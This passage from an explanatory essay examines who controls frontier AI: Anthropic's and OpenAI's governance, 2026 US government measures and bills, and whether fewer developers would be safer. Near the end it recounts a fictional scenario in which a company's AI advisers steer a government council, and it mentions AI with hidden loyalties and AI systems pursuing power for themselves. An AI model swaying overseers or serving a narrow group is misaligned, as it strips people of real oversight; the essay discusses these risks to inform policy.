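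The trust's agreement is not public, so it is hard to judge how secure the trust is. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end it, according to Fortune (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees' own class of shares lets them vote only on certain limited matters.

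Employees could be a useful check on the founders, since hundreds or thousands of them would have to go along with the founders' decisions. But Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI. If that allowed the company to run with far fewer people, the founders could need support from only a much smaller group.

OpenAI has given more formal power to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the business.

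| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders control the vote on the other three | The Foundation appoints and can remove all of them |
| Financial stake of those who choose | None for the trustees, about 10% for the founders before their planned gifts | 26% for the Foundation |
| Who can stop a release | Management, with no clear duty to defer to the board | Management, or the Foundation's safety committee |

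The OpenAI Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board, because its power comes from a special share. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) adds that the same share gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that the company's articles don't define. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition that has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and they want regulators to make the company explain these risks before it sells shares to the public.

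An agreement with California's attorney general lets the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is clearer than any in Anthropic's structure. But under OpenAI's framework, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough, so the committee would have to overrule that decision to halt a release.

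Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September, attends the company's board meetings but can't vote. But the agreement might not last. If the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, one person Fortune interviewed would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to reopen the agreement.

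OpenAI's history shows that a legal right can give its holder little power in practice. In November 2023 its board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, not concerns about safety.

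OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but the company could not run without its employees. If AI had been doing most of their work, the result would have depended on whose instructions it followed. A board that controlled the AI could have dismissed both Altman and the staff, while Altman might not have needed the staff's support if the AI had obeyed him.

### Whether US rules spread power or move it to the state

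A government can limit companies in ways that their own trustees can't. But a government that can stop any company's model also has a good deal of power over AI, and the American measures of 2026 differ in how many people would share that power.

In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. At the growth rate METR reported in November, a model a month ahead can do tasks about a fifth longer, so early access alone would not give officials much of an advantage. The public could benefit if officials used the time to find dangers. Because the order is tied to releases, it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

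The government's power to stop a release matters much more. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) judged that a licensing system now existed in practice.

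This moves power to the state, mostly to the executive branch. A law passed by Congress could have set out when officials may withdraw a model and how a company can appeal. Under an informal system, a company has to guess what officials want and may try to please them in unrelated matters. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding details in November. There may have been a good reason for the 19 days without the models, but outsiders can't easily judge whether the government would treat a critic and a political ally alike.

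The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, gives some work to people outside both the companies and the government. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Independent auditors could spread power by letting several groups see inside each company. But the accord is voluntary, and a company can drop an auditor for being too strict. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors have to check.

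The three main bills in Congress would all create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compares them:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
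- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

All three would move power from companies to government, but through legislation, which Congress can debate in public and amend. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, so a president who captured the federal regulator would still be constrained by laws in states such as California or New York. Within the SAFE AI Act, liability probably spreads power most widely, because a person harmed by a model could sue without waiting for an official to act, and a judge outside the Commerce Department would hear the case.

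Schiff's approval requirement would give the regulator the most control. It could stop a dangerous model before it did any harm, which liability can't do. It could also protect the largest companies from competition if smaller ones couldn't afford the process, or let a president delay a rival's product. The ability of the regulator's head to resist White House pressure would therefore matter almost as much as the safety tests.

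None of the bills had become law by early December. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. If METR's trend continued, the tasks AI can complete would become 32 times as long in that time.

### When fewer developers might be safer

Some concentration could make AI less dangerous. A developer without competitors would have no commercial reason to rush safety tests. If only one organisation could run models capable of designing a biological weapon, far fewer people could misuse them. If one country held all the power, wars between great powers would end. 80,000 Hours takes these arguments seriously but is unsure whether concentration would reduce the other risks from AI overall.

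Suppose each developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. With ten independent developers, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10% a year, and competition might raise it further. With one developer it stays at 1%, but no rival could resist if whoever controlled that developer tried to seize power. If there were also a 10% chance a year of such an attempt, having a single developer would be more dangerous. These numbers are invented, and a reader who thinks terrorism is more likely than a seizure of power could easily get the opposite answer.

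The comparison also leaves out how the world would get down to one developer. 80,000 Hours argues that competing to be the last one could push companies and governments to take greater risks, because the losers would lose everything. Governments can reduce racing and misuse in other ways, including safety rules for every developer and agreements between countries. Forethought recommends against merging AI projects into one unless other dangers make it necessary, and in that case recommends building in strong protections against a coup.

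A fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours shows how merging AI projects for safety might go wrong. In 2029 the United States fears that China will overtake it and puts all its AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president later proposes to block a merger between Apex and another company, the council's AI predicts that this would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. Apex can sway the council without a majority because the other members rely on its systems to understand their choices.

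Attempts to prevent such an outcome can also backfire. Public warnings about how a small group might seize power could give someone the idea, or persuade rivals to try first. People who hope to gain from concentration may organise against new rules. Closer government oversight can make it harder for a chief executive to seize power but easier for an official. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now without working on it directly. It counted only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk, and as of September 2025 it knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

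It favours measures that are hard to misuse, such as transparency and audits of models' goals. Audits also help against AI systems that might pursue power for themselves. A legislature could audit an army's AI for hidden loyalties to make sure that it obeys the law. But a dictator who kept human soldiers because he distrusted machines could use the same audit to make sure that the AI would obey only him, and might then replace the soldiers.
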